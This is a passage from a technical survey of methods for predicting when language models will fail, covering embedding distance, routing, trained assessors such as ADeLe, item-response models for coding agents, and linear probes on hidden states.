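But this was a hard test with a crude embedding. Variants of one template have nearly identical prompts, which makes them hard to tell apart. Mondorf and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of the prompt's words before the model had processed them, which discards word order. "Ann has 3 apples and Bob has 5" gets the same position as "Ann has 5 apples and Bob has 3". *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) reports that simple averages of the probabilities a model gives to a prompt's words also often failed to separate errors from successes, while more detailed features of the same probabilities did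 better. The LPDS result is therefore evidence against using averaged word embeddings, but it doesn't rule out other ways of predicting errors before the model answers.

Prompt distance, though a weak predictor, was still useful for finding test items. Mondorf and colleagues started with one variant of a problem and changed one name or number at a time. They first filtered the candidates by prompt distance, which takes little compute, then had the model answer the rest and kept the 16 variants with the most distant answers for the next round. Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy was 9.0% lower on the school maths problems found this way than on the original problems, compared with 2.2% lower on the same number of random variants. A supervisor could use such a search to collect failures before deploying a model, but not to estimate its error rate in ordinary use.

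### When a whole kind of item is missing

In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (October 2026), Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues examined what happens when the reference set contains nothing of the same kind as the new item. They studied *routing*, which means choosing which model should answer a prompt, using two collections of recorded results, RouterBench (34,771 prompts from seven benchmarks, 11 models) and SPROUT (43,887 prompts from six benchmarks, 13 models). They called each benchmark a family.

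The paper's nearest-neighbour router finds the 100 past prompts closest to a new one, averages each model's results and costs on them, and picks the model with the best balance of the two. When the reference set included the new prompt's own family, 95.5% of the neighbours on RouterBench and 97.3% on SPROUT came from that family, compared with about 30% of prompts picked at random. The router worked well, but so did looking up which model was best for the prompt's family.

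The researchers then removed each family in turn from the reference set. On average, a single other family supplied 78.4% of a prompt's neighbours on RouterBench and 84.1% on SPROUT. That family was rarely the one whose results best predicted the differences between the models. The table shows the resulting scores, calculated as accuracy minus a cost penalty and averaged over 13 penalty sizes.

| Method, with the prompt's family removed | RouterBench | SPROUT |
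|---|---|---|
| Always use the best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| 100 neighbours, semantic encoder | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| 100 neighbours, semantic encoder, same answer format only | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| 100 neighbours, hidden state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

Neighbours found with the semantic encoder worked no better than one fixed model. Neighbours found with Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state after reading the prompt worked better, partly because the hidden state grouped prompts by answer format. On SPROUT, 90.2% of these neighbours had the same format as the new prompt (multiple-choice or free-form), compared with 58.9% for the semantic encoder. A multiple-choice physics question may have more in common with a multiple-choice history question than with a physics problem that needs a written solution, because a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question.

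Routing is not quite the same as predicting errors. A question's neighbours might correctly show that it is hard for all 11 models without helping to choose between them. On RouterBench, most of the gain from hidden states also came from better estimates of cost. Torti and colleagues measured the prediction of results separately, and hidden states reduced its squared error by 13.6% on RouterBench and 22.2% on SPROUT. But when cost didn't count, no router beat the best single model on unseen families.

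### Failures that five attempts miss

Prompts that look equally safe after a few attempts can have very different failure rates. A model that fails a prompt 2% of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding on all of five attempts, but a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested whether embeddings can show which of these prompts deserve more attempts. They counted unsafe responses, not wrong answers, as failures. They gave two small models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and collected five responses to each. Qwen 2.5 7B had no failures on 4,923 prompts, but it failed at least once on 790 of them (16.0%) in a separate run of 150 responses per prompt. Gemma 3n E4B had no failures on 5,610 prompts, but it failed at least once on 214 of them (3.8%) in the longer run.

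Using only the first five responses, the researchers ranked the prompts that had no failures and selected the riskiest tenth. The table shows how many times more hidden failures each method found than random selection would.

| Ranking method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prompt first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Sparsity and other distances in a similarity graph | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Share of failing prompts among the 20 nearest | 2.31 | 1.82 |
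| Similarity to the five nearest failing prompts | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Classifier using the embedding and features of the wording | 2.54 | 1.87 |

The similarity graph links each prompt to its 20 nearest neighbours, and the second row uses only distances within that graph, such as the average distance to those neighbours. Closeness to known failures predicted errors clearly better than sparsity did for both models. It did nearly as well as the trained classifier, although it needs no training beyond the embedding. Adding the graph features and the benchmark's labels to the classifier helped for Gemma (2.06) but not for Qwen (2.50).

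A model can still fail on a prompt with a low score. Even with the classifier, about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's fell outside the selected tenth of prompts. The labels also contained errors, because an AI judge marked the responses and agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200.

### Grouping failures by what went wrong

Closeness to past failures is most useful for predicting errors when a model's errors tend to resemble each other. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) finds that language models' errors in mathematics form tighter and better separated clusters in embedding space than people's errors do. But clusters based on the questions alone can mix different kinds of error. For example, two questions about planetary orbits may be close together even though the model recalled a fact incorrectly in one and made an arithmetic error in the other.

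Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, cluster a model's failures using embeddings that include a description of each error. Their system generates new questions with answers it can check and looks for ones that the tested model gets wrong. For each failure, GPT-5.2 compares the tested model's answer with the correct one and describes the mistake. The system embeds the question together with this description, and a clustering program finds dense groups of failures. A language model then identifies what each group has in common by examining a few failures from its centre and a few from its edge, each paired with the nearest question that the tested model got right.

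For DeepSeek-V3.2, failures on ProbeLLM's questions formed ten clusters averaging about 11 failures each, while failures from existing benchmarks formed four averaging about 30. The smaller clusters give a reviewer more specific patterns to look for. But between 32% and 51% of failures, depending on the model, fitted no cluster, so a reviewer who looked only for these patterns would miss errors like those.

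A supervisor can't place a new item in this embedding, because describing the error requires the correct answer. The supervisor can still apply the written description of each cluster to new items. If one cluster consists of unit-conversion errors, the supervisor can flag new questions that require converting units. These descriptions need updating when the model changes. Huang and colleagues found 16 clusters for GPT-3.5 and five for GPT-5.2, whose remaining failures included a group in a narrow area of spectroscopy.

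### Topic, or something more

A distance score can appear to predict errors just because it reflects which benchmark an item came from. Suppose a model fails 40% of 1,000 items from one benchmark and 5% of 1,000 from another. A score that is high for every item in the first and low for every item in the second has an AUROC of 0.75, even if it is no better than chance within each benchmark. A supervisor who receives items from both could rank them equally well using only the two failure rates, and one who receives items from a single benchmark would gain nothing from the score.

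To check whether distance adds any information beyond the topic, the supervisor can calculate the AUROC separately within each topic. Torti and colleagues made a related comparison, measuring each prompt's difficulty by the share of models that solved it. Within a topic, a prompt's ten nearest neighbours were only 4% closer to it in difficulty than random prompts on RouterBench, and 25% closer on SPROUT. Even the 25% may partly reflect narrower subtopics within the labelled topics.

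LPDS provides the clearest evidence that embedding scores carry information beyond topic, because all its comparisons were within one template, but computing its scores required the finished answer. Broadwater and Broadwater provide some evidence that errors can be predicted from the prompt. They kept prompts with the same intent out of each other's reference sets, and closeness to failures still helped predict errors, though all the prompts came from one safety benchmark.

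Before the model answers, sparsity alone is a weak reason to expect an error. Results on nearby items are more useful if the reference set includes items of the same kind. A nearest-neighbour search always returns neighbours, however distant or irrelevant, so the supervisor should set a distance beyond which the score counts as missing. The supervisor should check a random sample of the items past that limit until there are enough results to estimate how often the model fails on them.

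## Predictors trained on a model's past results

A nearest-neighbour search counts two items as similar whenever their embeddings are close, even if what they share has nothing to do with the model's errors. An assessor, which estimates success without seeing the model's answer, can learn from past results which features of an item are associated with failure. A *feature* is any number that describes the item, such as its length or a rating of how much logic it requires. An assessor needs only items and scored results, so it also works for closed models, whose internal activations the supervisor can't read.

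Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed proposed assessors, which are predictors trained on a model's past results, in 2022. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) describes an early experiment in which a small language model could have rejected almost half of the items that much larger models got wrong, before anyone ran the larger models. The small model may also have rejected many items that the larger models got right, so this figure alone doesn't show how useful it was.

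### How to build an assessor

The supervisor starts with items that have known answers, runs the model on them with the same settings it will have in use, and records each success or failure. The model should not have trained on these items, or it will do better on them than on new ones. A few thousand results may be enough. On a collection of reasoning questions, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo found that assessors trained on 3,000 results did nearly as well as those trained on about 21,000, as long as the new items were of the same kinds as the training items.

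Next, the supervisor describes each item by features that will also be available for new items, which rules out anything taken from the correct answer. A classifier then learns how the features relate to success. The simplest choice is logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight. With ratings for logic and factual knowledge, the fitted formula might be

$$P = \sigma(4 - 0.8 \times \text{logic} - 0.5 \times \text{knowledge})$$

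An item rated 3 for logic and 1 for knowledge would then have a 0.75 chance of success. Raising the logic rating to 5 would lower the chance to 0.38.

A *random forest* averages the results of many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the logic rating is above 3. It can represent interactions that a weighted sum can't, such as logic mattering more in long problems.

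The supervisor sets aside some results to choose between versions of the classifier and others to test the final one. For a new item, the supervisor computes the same features and gets a probability of success without running the model.

### Comparing features

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) trained assessors on the results of 15 language models, using three kinds of features. *Nature* published their paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, in 2026.

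| | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model | Rated demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the item | average of the embeddings of its words | its full text | 18 ratings, plus how hard it is to guess |
| Classifier | random forest | Llama 3.1 8B, trained further to predict success | random forest |
| Training time for each supervised model | 160 seconds on a laptop processor | 300 hours on a graphics processor | 4 seconds on a laptop processor |
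| Can a person see why an item looks risky? | no | no | yes |

The four seconds don't include the ratings, which took 289,944 judgements by GPT-4o. But the ratings describe the items, so they can be reused for any model later run on those items. A new item needs 18 ratings before the assessor can make a forecast, and those ratings may cost more than having a small model answer the item.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo found that OpenAI's embeddings of the whole text usually predicted success better than averaged word embeddings on familiar kinds of item. On unfamiliar kinds they often did worse, possibly because a richer description also gives the classifier more coincidental patterns to learn.

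### How ADeLe rates an item

The demand ratings come from ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a set of 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Each item is rated on the following scales.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming concepts, finding relevant information, critical thinking, judging what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
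| Knowledge (5) | applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, everyday knowledge |
| Other demands (2) | atypicality (how unlikely it is that the item has appeared elsewhere), volume (the logarithm of the time a competent person needs) |
| Not a demand | unguessability (the percentage chance that a guess is wrong, for example 75 with four options) |

Each of the 18 demands is rated from 0 (none) to 5 (very high or beyond). GPT-4o rates an item on one scale at a time, using a rubric with a description of each level and three examples. It reasons step by step before giving a whole number. In one familiar puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might get a 4 for modelling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

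Five of the researchers checked the ratings on 50 items per scale. Three of them rated each item, and the group settled the larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the group averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and was lowest for applied sciences, at 0.75. People who know the scales well can therefore apply them much as GPT-4o does, though reviewers who had no part in writing them might agree less. Fifty ratings took a person 30 to 60 minutes, so rating the whole collection by hand would take about 2,900 to 5,800 hours.

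### Reading a model's abilities from its success curves

ADeLe also measures the model on the same 18 scales. For each scale, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues plot the model's success rate at each demand level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. They use only items on which no other demand is higher than the plotted one, because a model that fails a question with a knowledge level of 2 and a logic level of 5 may have failed because of the logic. The model's *ability* is the level at which the curve falls to 50% success.

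Llama 3.1 405B, for example, got 62% of 3,785 items right, which gave it an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 item would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. Unlike an ability from item response theory, this figure also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. It does depend on the mix of items at each level, since those items can also have other demands up to the same level.

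Suppose a model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales and an item has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The model's abilities exceed the demands on every scale except the second, where its ability is 2 and the demand is 4. We would predict a failure and attribute it to the second ability. A supervisor who can't change the model could try to reduce that demand.

Turning the comparison into a probability is less simple. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try a formula that needs no training. It applies σ to each ability minus the matching demand and combines the results in a generalised mean:

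$$S = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(a_i - d_i)^r\right)^{1/r}$$

In the example, the four values of σ are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. With r = 0.25, the setting that ranked items best, the forecast is 0.57 (without unguessability, which the full formula includes). The three high values make up for the low one, so this is hardly a prediction of failure. Across the 15 models, the formula had an average AUROC of 0.76, but its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average. It can help sort items, but a trained assessor is better at both ranking and forecasting.

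### How well the demands predicted success

The main test had three levels of difficulty. For familiar tasks, the assessor had trained on other items from the same task. For new tasks and new benchmarks, the researchers removed the whole task or benchmark from the training data. The table gives the AUROC, with the calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed success rates) in brackets. Both are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

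| Test items | Rated demands | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.011) | 0.81 (0.032) | 0.84 (0.043) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.022) | 0.74 (0.047) | 0.79 (0.075) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.037) | 0.48 (0.114) | 0.69 (0.121) |

Forecasting each model's average accuracy for every item would give an AUROC of 0.5.

On familiar tasks, the demands are better calibrated and cost less than the fine-tuned model, but they rank items no better. On new benchmarks, they also rank items better. The word embeddings rank items worse than chance on these benchmarks, with AUROCs of about 0.40 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for Llama 3.1 405B. A reviewer who used those scores to choose which answers to check would probably find fewer errors than one who chose at random.

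The averages don't show that the demand-based assessor's AUROC generally fell more for reasoning models when it was tested on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, it was 0.85 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, it was 0.88, 0.85 and 0.83. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, it fell by 0.08 to 0.14 for the six reasoning models and by 0.03 to 0.09 for the other nine. The fine-tuned Llama's AUROC for o1 on new benchmarks was 0.70, so the demand-based assessor was hardly any better at separating o1's errors from its correct answers, although it was much better calibrated.

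Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues blame this partly on a shortage of very hard items. O1 answered 84% of the collection correctly and often succeeded even at level 5. Today's best models are much stronger than o1, so a supervisor would need harder items to collect enough failures for training.

The researchers also removed items that GPT-4o rated as very ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, then another 12% because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. A company can't filter its users' requests this way, and an assessor may do worse on vague questions. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not an accuracy and comes from familiar tasks.

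### Which ratings matter

An assessor using only atypicality, volume and unguessability averaged an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks but 0.64 on new benchmarks. Much of what an assessor learns about familiar items can therefore come from their novelty, length and format. But the assessor doesn't depend on these features, since leaving out all three lowered its AUROC by only about 0.01 to 0.02 in each test.

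Six features did nearly as well as all 19 on new benchmarks (0.742 against 0.747). They were unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, logical reasoning, forming concepts, finding relevant information and judging what one knows. A company could start with these six to reduce the number of ratings it needs, but it should check them on its own model because the most useful features vary between models. Volume, for example, was among the top ten for the OpenAI and Llama models but not for the DeepSeek ones.

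### Human-readable features and human difficulty

People can understand ADeLe's scales, but GPT-4o assigns every level by reading the item, and nobody counted how many people got these items wrong. The researchers did consider human ability when they defined the levels. By their rule of thumb, about one person in a thousand could answer a level-4 question. The Volume scale also estimates how long a person would take to complete an item, which is one measure of human difficulty.

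The separate, human-readable scales can distinguish items that equally few people get right, so they can predict failures that human difficulty misses. Suppose only one person in a thousand can answer a question about an obscure treaty, and equally few can solve a puzzle with a long chain of deductions. The treaty question requires knowledge at level 4 and little else, while the puzzle requires logic at level 4. A model with abilities of 5 in the relevant knowledge and 2 in logic will probably answer the first and fail the second. A reviewer who relied on human difficulty would have no reason to check the puzzle first.

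ADeLe supports this argument but doesn't settle it, because the main tests did not compare the ratings with people's measured error rates on the same items. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also tried Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education whose six categories run from knowledge to evaluation. With those ratings, their untrained formula had an AUROC of at most 0.70, compared with 0.76 with ADeLe's scales. This suggests that the choice of scales matters, and that a scheme familiar to teachers won't necessarily do as well as ADeLe's.

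A reviewer can also use the ratings to decide what to check. If a contract question has a logic demand of 5 and the model's logic ability is 3.5, the reviewer can concentrate on the steps of the argument and spend less time on the quoted facts. But the scales cover only text, so they don't help with tasks such as reading a tangled drawing or reacting to a moving screen, which people find easy and models often fail.

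### Predicting the difficulty of coding tasks

Each of ADeLe's main assessors is trained on the results of a single model. Another approach keeps the Rasch formula from item response theory and predicts a new item's difficulty from its description. Truong and colleagues (2025) did this for question-answering benchmarks, using a linear function of each question's embedding.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extend the method to coding agents. An agent combines a language model with a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. They estimate a separate ability for each and add them together:

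$$P = \sigma(\theta_{\text{model}} + \theta_{\text{scaffold}} - \hat\beta)$$

With a model ability of 1.0, a scaffold ability of 0.5 and a predicted difficulty of 2.0, the agent has a 0.38 chance of success. A scaffold with an ability of 1.2 would raise that to 0.55.

The researchers first estimate the difficulties of past tasks from agents' results. They then fit a formula that predicts those difficulties from a list of task features f:

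$$\hat\beta = w \cdot f + b$$

The weights w minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights, which makes the formula less likely to fit noise. Truong and colleagues had estimated abilities and weights together, but Ge and colleagues got better results in their tests by fitting them in two stages.

The features are an embedding of the task and a set of 15 ratings by a language model, such as how much specialised knowledge the task needs and how easy the result is to verify. The researchers tested both on four benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, agents repair existing software. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 they work in a command-line environment, and in GSO they make programs faster. The table gives the AUROCs. In the last two columns, the whole benchmark was new to the predictor.

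| Method | Verified, new tasks | Terminal-Bench, new tasks | Pro, new tasks | GSO, new tasks | Pro, new benchmark | GSO, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate only | 0.718 | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| Embedding | 0.824 | 0.767 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| Ratings by a language model | 0.840 | 0.794 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Embedding and ratings | 0.841 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.674 | 0.719 |
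| Difficulty fitted to all results, including the test results | 0.945 | 0.932 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.913 | 0.912 |

These AUROCs are not comparable with ADeLe's, because the test mixes strong and weak agents. The simplest method uses the agents' averages and no information about individual tasks, yet it scores about 0.7, because a random success probably came from a stronger agent than a random failure. For someone supervising a single agent, the same method would score 0.5. The gain over the top row is therefore more informative than the score. It is 0.06 to 0.12 for new tasks with both kinds of features, and 0.11 to 0.13 for new benchmarks with the ratings alone.

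Some of the features would also be missing in ordinary use. The full descriptions include the reference solution and the tests that check an agent's work, but a company that gives an agent a new job usually doesn't have the solution. In a separate comparison, ratings based on the problem statement alone scored 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified, while ratings that also used the code, tests and solution scored 0.845. The difference was 0.064 on GSO, 0.032 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.010 on Terminal-Bench.

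Like any Rasch model, the formula can't represent one agent's unusual weakness with, say, database code, but an assessor trained on that agent's own results could learn it.

Separating the model from the scaffold is most useful when a company combines the two in a new way. For new combinations of known models and known scaffolds, on tasks that other agents had already tried, Ge and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench, compared with 0.852 and 0.839 when using each task's average success rate. The method can't make predictions for a model or scaffold that is missing from the data. Simply adding the effects of the model and scaffold may also stop working as developers train models to work with particular scaffolds.

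### Sharing an assessor between models

Collecting thousands of results for every new model is expensive. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo instead train one assessor on the results of many earlier models. To predict whether a model will get an item right, the assessor uses the item's features and a record of which items in a small reference set that model got right. A new model therefore needs to be run only on the reference set before the assessor can forecast its other results.

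They tested this on two collections, one with 4,285 items and 30 models from various developers, and the other with 37,529 reasoning items and 14 OpenAI models. They made the test models as different as possible from those used in training. For the OpenAI collection, for example, the assessor learned from models up to GPT-3.5 and predicted the results of four versions of GPT-4.

Using more than about 100 reference items brought little improvement. Items picked at random worked as well as items chosen by more elaborate methods. On familiar kinds of item, the shared assessor was only slightly worse than an assessor built for the new model alone, which needed 3,000 results in one collection and about 26,000 in the other. The shared assessor usually matched or beat assessors that used only the 100 new results or only the earlier models' results.

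The advantage disappeared when the researchers held out whole types of task, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning. No method was consistently best, and most forecasts were poor, including those of assessors built for the new model alone. A hundred results can therefore replace thousands when the new model will do familiar types of task, but they don't make forecasts reliable for unfamiliar ones.

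Adapting the forecasts to a new model requires that model's record of successes. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also trained a single assessor on all 15 models, using the demand ratings and a label for each model. It did about as well as the separate assessors on familiar tasks (0.838 against 0.839), but a label doesn't help with a model that was not in the assessor's training data.

### When the model changes

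Developers regularly replace their models and withdraw old versions, so an assessor can go out of date even if the work stays the same. A new version may fail less often overall but start failing on items that the old one got right. The supervisor should treat a new scaffold, or a change in how long the model may reason, like a new version.

The quickest check is to run the new version on about 100 random items with known answers and compare the results with the old assessor's forecasts. If the forecasts add up to 10 failures and the new version fails 20 items, the assessor is out of date, since chance would rarely move the total by more than about 6. A matching total is weaker evidence that the assessor still works, because the failures may have moved to different items. A hundred items are also too few to test how well the assessor ranks items by risk of failure. If the new version fails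 only 5 of them, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.12.

The supervisor can put the same 100 results into a shared assessor and use its forecasts while collecting enough results to train a new one. If only the scaffold has changed, and other agents have already used the new scaffold, adding the model's ability to the scaffold's gives a starting estimate of the agent's ability. In a test with 30 such agents on SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues found that this estimate was as accurate as one from about 10 random tasks. After about 40 tasks, the starting estimate no longer made a difference.

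A supervisor who uses demand ratings has to run each new model on the test items but can reuse the items' ratings. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues offer a reduced set of 6,179 items, which gave nearly the same ability profiles as the full set. They recommend the reduced set for intermediate versions of a model and the full set for final results. If the supervisor switches to a different rating model, the new rater should rate the old items again, because an assessor trained on one rater's levels may be less accurate with another's.

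## Signals the model gives before and during its answer

An assessor works only from a description of the item. A supervisor with access to the model's internals can get more direct evidence by recording its activations after it reads a question, or the probabilities it assigns to words as it writes. Anyone can also ask the model how likely it is to succeed.

### How a linear probe works

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and pass each token through a series of layers. Every layer produces a hidden state for each token, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers, used here to predict whether the model will get the question right.

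To build one, the supervisor gives the model questions with known answers and records the hidden state at the end of each prompt, before the model has written anything. The model then answers, and the supervisor labels each question as a success or a failure. A logistic regression finds the weights w and constant b that best fit

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where h is the hidden state. With thousands of weights and perhaps only a few hundred questions, the regression needs a penalty on large weights. As with an assessor, the supervisor sets aside some questions for choosing between versions of the probe, which can differ in the penalty, the layer and the exact token, and others for a final test.

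Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use an even simpler method. They average the hidden states of the questions the model got right (μ₁) and of those it got wrong (μ₀), then measure where a new question lies along the line between the two averages:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\left(h - \tfrac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2}\right)\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\lVert \mu_1-\mu_0 \rVert}$$

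Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for successes and (0, −2) for failures. The midpoint is (2, −0.5), and the line from the failure average to the success average runs in the direction (4, 3), which has length 5. A new question at (3, 1) is (1, 1.5) away from the midpoint, so its score is (1 × 4 + 1.5 × 3)/5 = 1.7. The score is positive, which puts the question on the success side. Such scores can be used to rank questions, but they aren't probabilities.

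### People and models on the same competition problems

Lugoloobi and colleagues used nearly 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Each problem had a human difficulty rating, estimated with IRT from secondary-school students' results, and the researchers measured how often several open models solved it. They trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the human difficulty and the other to predict the model's own success rate. For comparison, they made predictions from the problem's words and from its length. The table gives the Spearman correlations on problems that were not used to train the predictors. GPT-OSS-20B is an open OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort.

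| Predictor | Human difficulty, all models | Success rate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Success rate, GPT-OSS, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.83–0.87 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Words in the problem | 0.72–0.74 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Length | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Surprisingly, a model's hidden state predicts students' performance better than the model's own. Part of the gap comes from the labels. The human difficulties draw on many students, but the researchers ran GPT-OSS only five times per problem, so its success rate could take just six values. At high effort it solved most problems, so many are tied at the highest success rate. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B had 50 attempts per problem and the correlation for its success rate was still only 0.64, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

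In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) had found a similar gap across 60 models. Their best correlation was 0.88 for human difficulty on AMC problems and 0.58 for difficulty estimated from other models' results on school maths problems. The gap could have come from using two different sets of problems, but the later study rules this out.

Nevertheless, at every level of effort, the probe for the model's own success was better than human difficulty at separating the AMC problems that GPT-OSS failed from those it solved. (A problem counted as solved if the most common of the model's five answers was right.) This is strong evidence for aiming oversight at problems that are difficult for the model, because the human difficulty measure was based on real students' results on the same problems, rather than on a crude label such as school grade. The correlation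 between the probe's predictions and human difficulty also fell as the model reasoned more, from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort.

### Why more reasoning weakens the warning

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the probe's average AUROC on three sets of maths problems fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. The results for the individual sets are less uniform.

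| Problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Average of these three | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AMC | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

AIME 2025, a harder competition, has only 30 problems, and GPT-OSS got 28 of them right at high effort, so the 0.38 is based on only two failures. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77, and the MATH figure doesn't fall. The AMC result is better evidence of a real decline because it comes from 2,975 test problems.

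Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the average at high effort from 0.64 to 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as a sign that the information is still there in a more complicated form. But the network did better only on AIME and did slightly worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K, which casts doubt on this suggested remedy.

One would still expect a decline, because the supervisor records the hidden state before the model writes its reasoning, which may run to thousands of tokens. Whether the model succeeds depends on which approach it tries during that reasoning and whether it detects its own errors.

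Longer reasoning also tends to remove the failures that were easiest to predict. Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 problems at low effort, 30 that look hard from the start and 10 that look easy. If longer reasoning lets it solve 25 of the hard-looking problems and 5 of the easy-looking ones, 10 failures remain and only half of them look hard, down from three quarters. A probe that recognises hard-looking problems is then less useful for predicting failures.

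The length of the reasoning is an ambiguous substitute for the probe. Longer answers were wrong more often, so length has some value as a warning. But GPT-OSS also wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, and this tendency grew with reasoning effort. A reviewer who read only the longest answers would therefore be selecting partly for human difficulty.

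### Facts, sums and word problems

A probe might just recognise the kind of question it was trained on. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters by training probes on trivia questions and applying them to other kinds of question. They compared the probes with assessors trained on OpenAI's embeddings of the same trivia questions, and with the models' stated confidence from 0 to 100%. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

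| Questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (new questions) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On familiar trivia, the assessor was slightly better than the probe, so access to the model's internals gave no advantage. The probe did better when the type of question changed. It carried over well to questions about cities and birth years, and even to sums, where the assessor ranked questions worse than chance. About 160 trivia questions were enough to train a usable probe, and 2,560 were enough to train one as good as the full set of 48,540 did.

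The trivia probe failed on word problems, which take several steps. But probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself reached AUROCs of roughly 0.63 to 0.78 on new GSM8K problems, so the failure doesn't show that the hidden state lacks the relevant information. What predicts success at recalling a fact seems to differ from what predicts success at a chain of calculations.

Even within mathematics, a probe's performance depends on the questions used to train it. For GPT-OSS at high effort, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of only 0.66 on MATH, compared with 0.86 for a probe trained on MATH. The MATH probe did as well on GSM8K as the probe trained on GSM8K. A varied training set is therefore safer, and the supervisor should include every kind of work the model will do.

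A probe can miss subtle errors. Many of the wrong answers that Mistral 7B's probe rated most likely to be right were near misses, such as 1892 for the birth year of A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. The answers it rated least likely to be right included replies in which the model said it didn't know.

### Predicting whether code will work

Code suits this kind of study because tests can mark it automatically. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40% of the tasks. A probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted which attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.88, averaged over 50 random splits of the tasks into training and test sets.

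Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66. To find out how much of the probe's success came from length, Di Cicco predicted each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe still reached an AUROC of 0.84.

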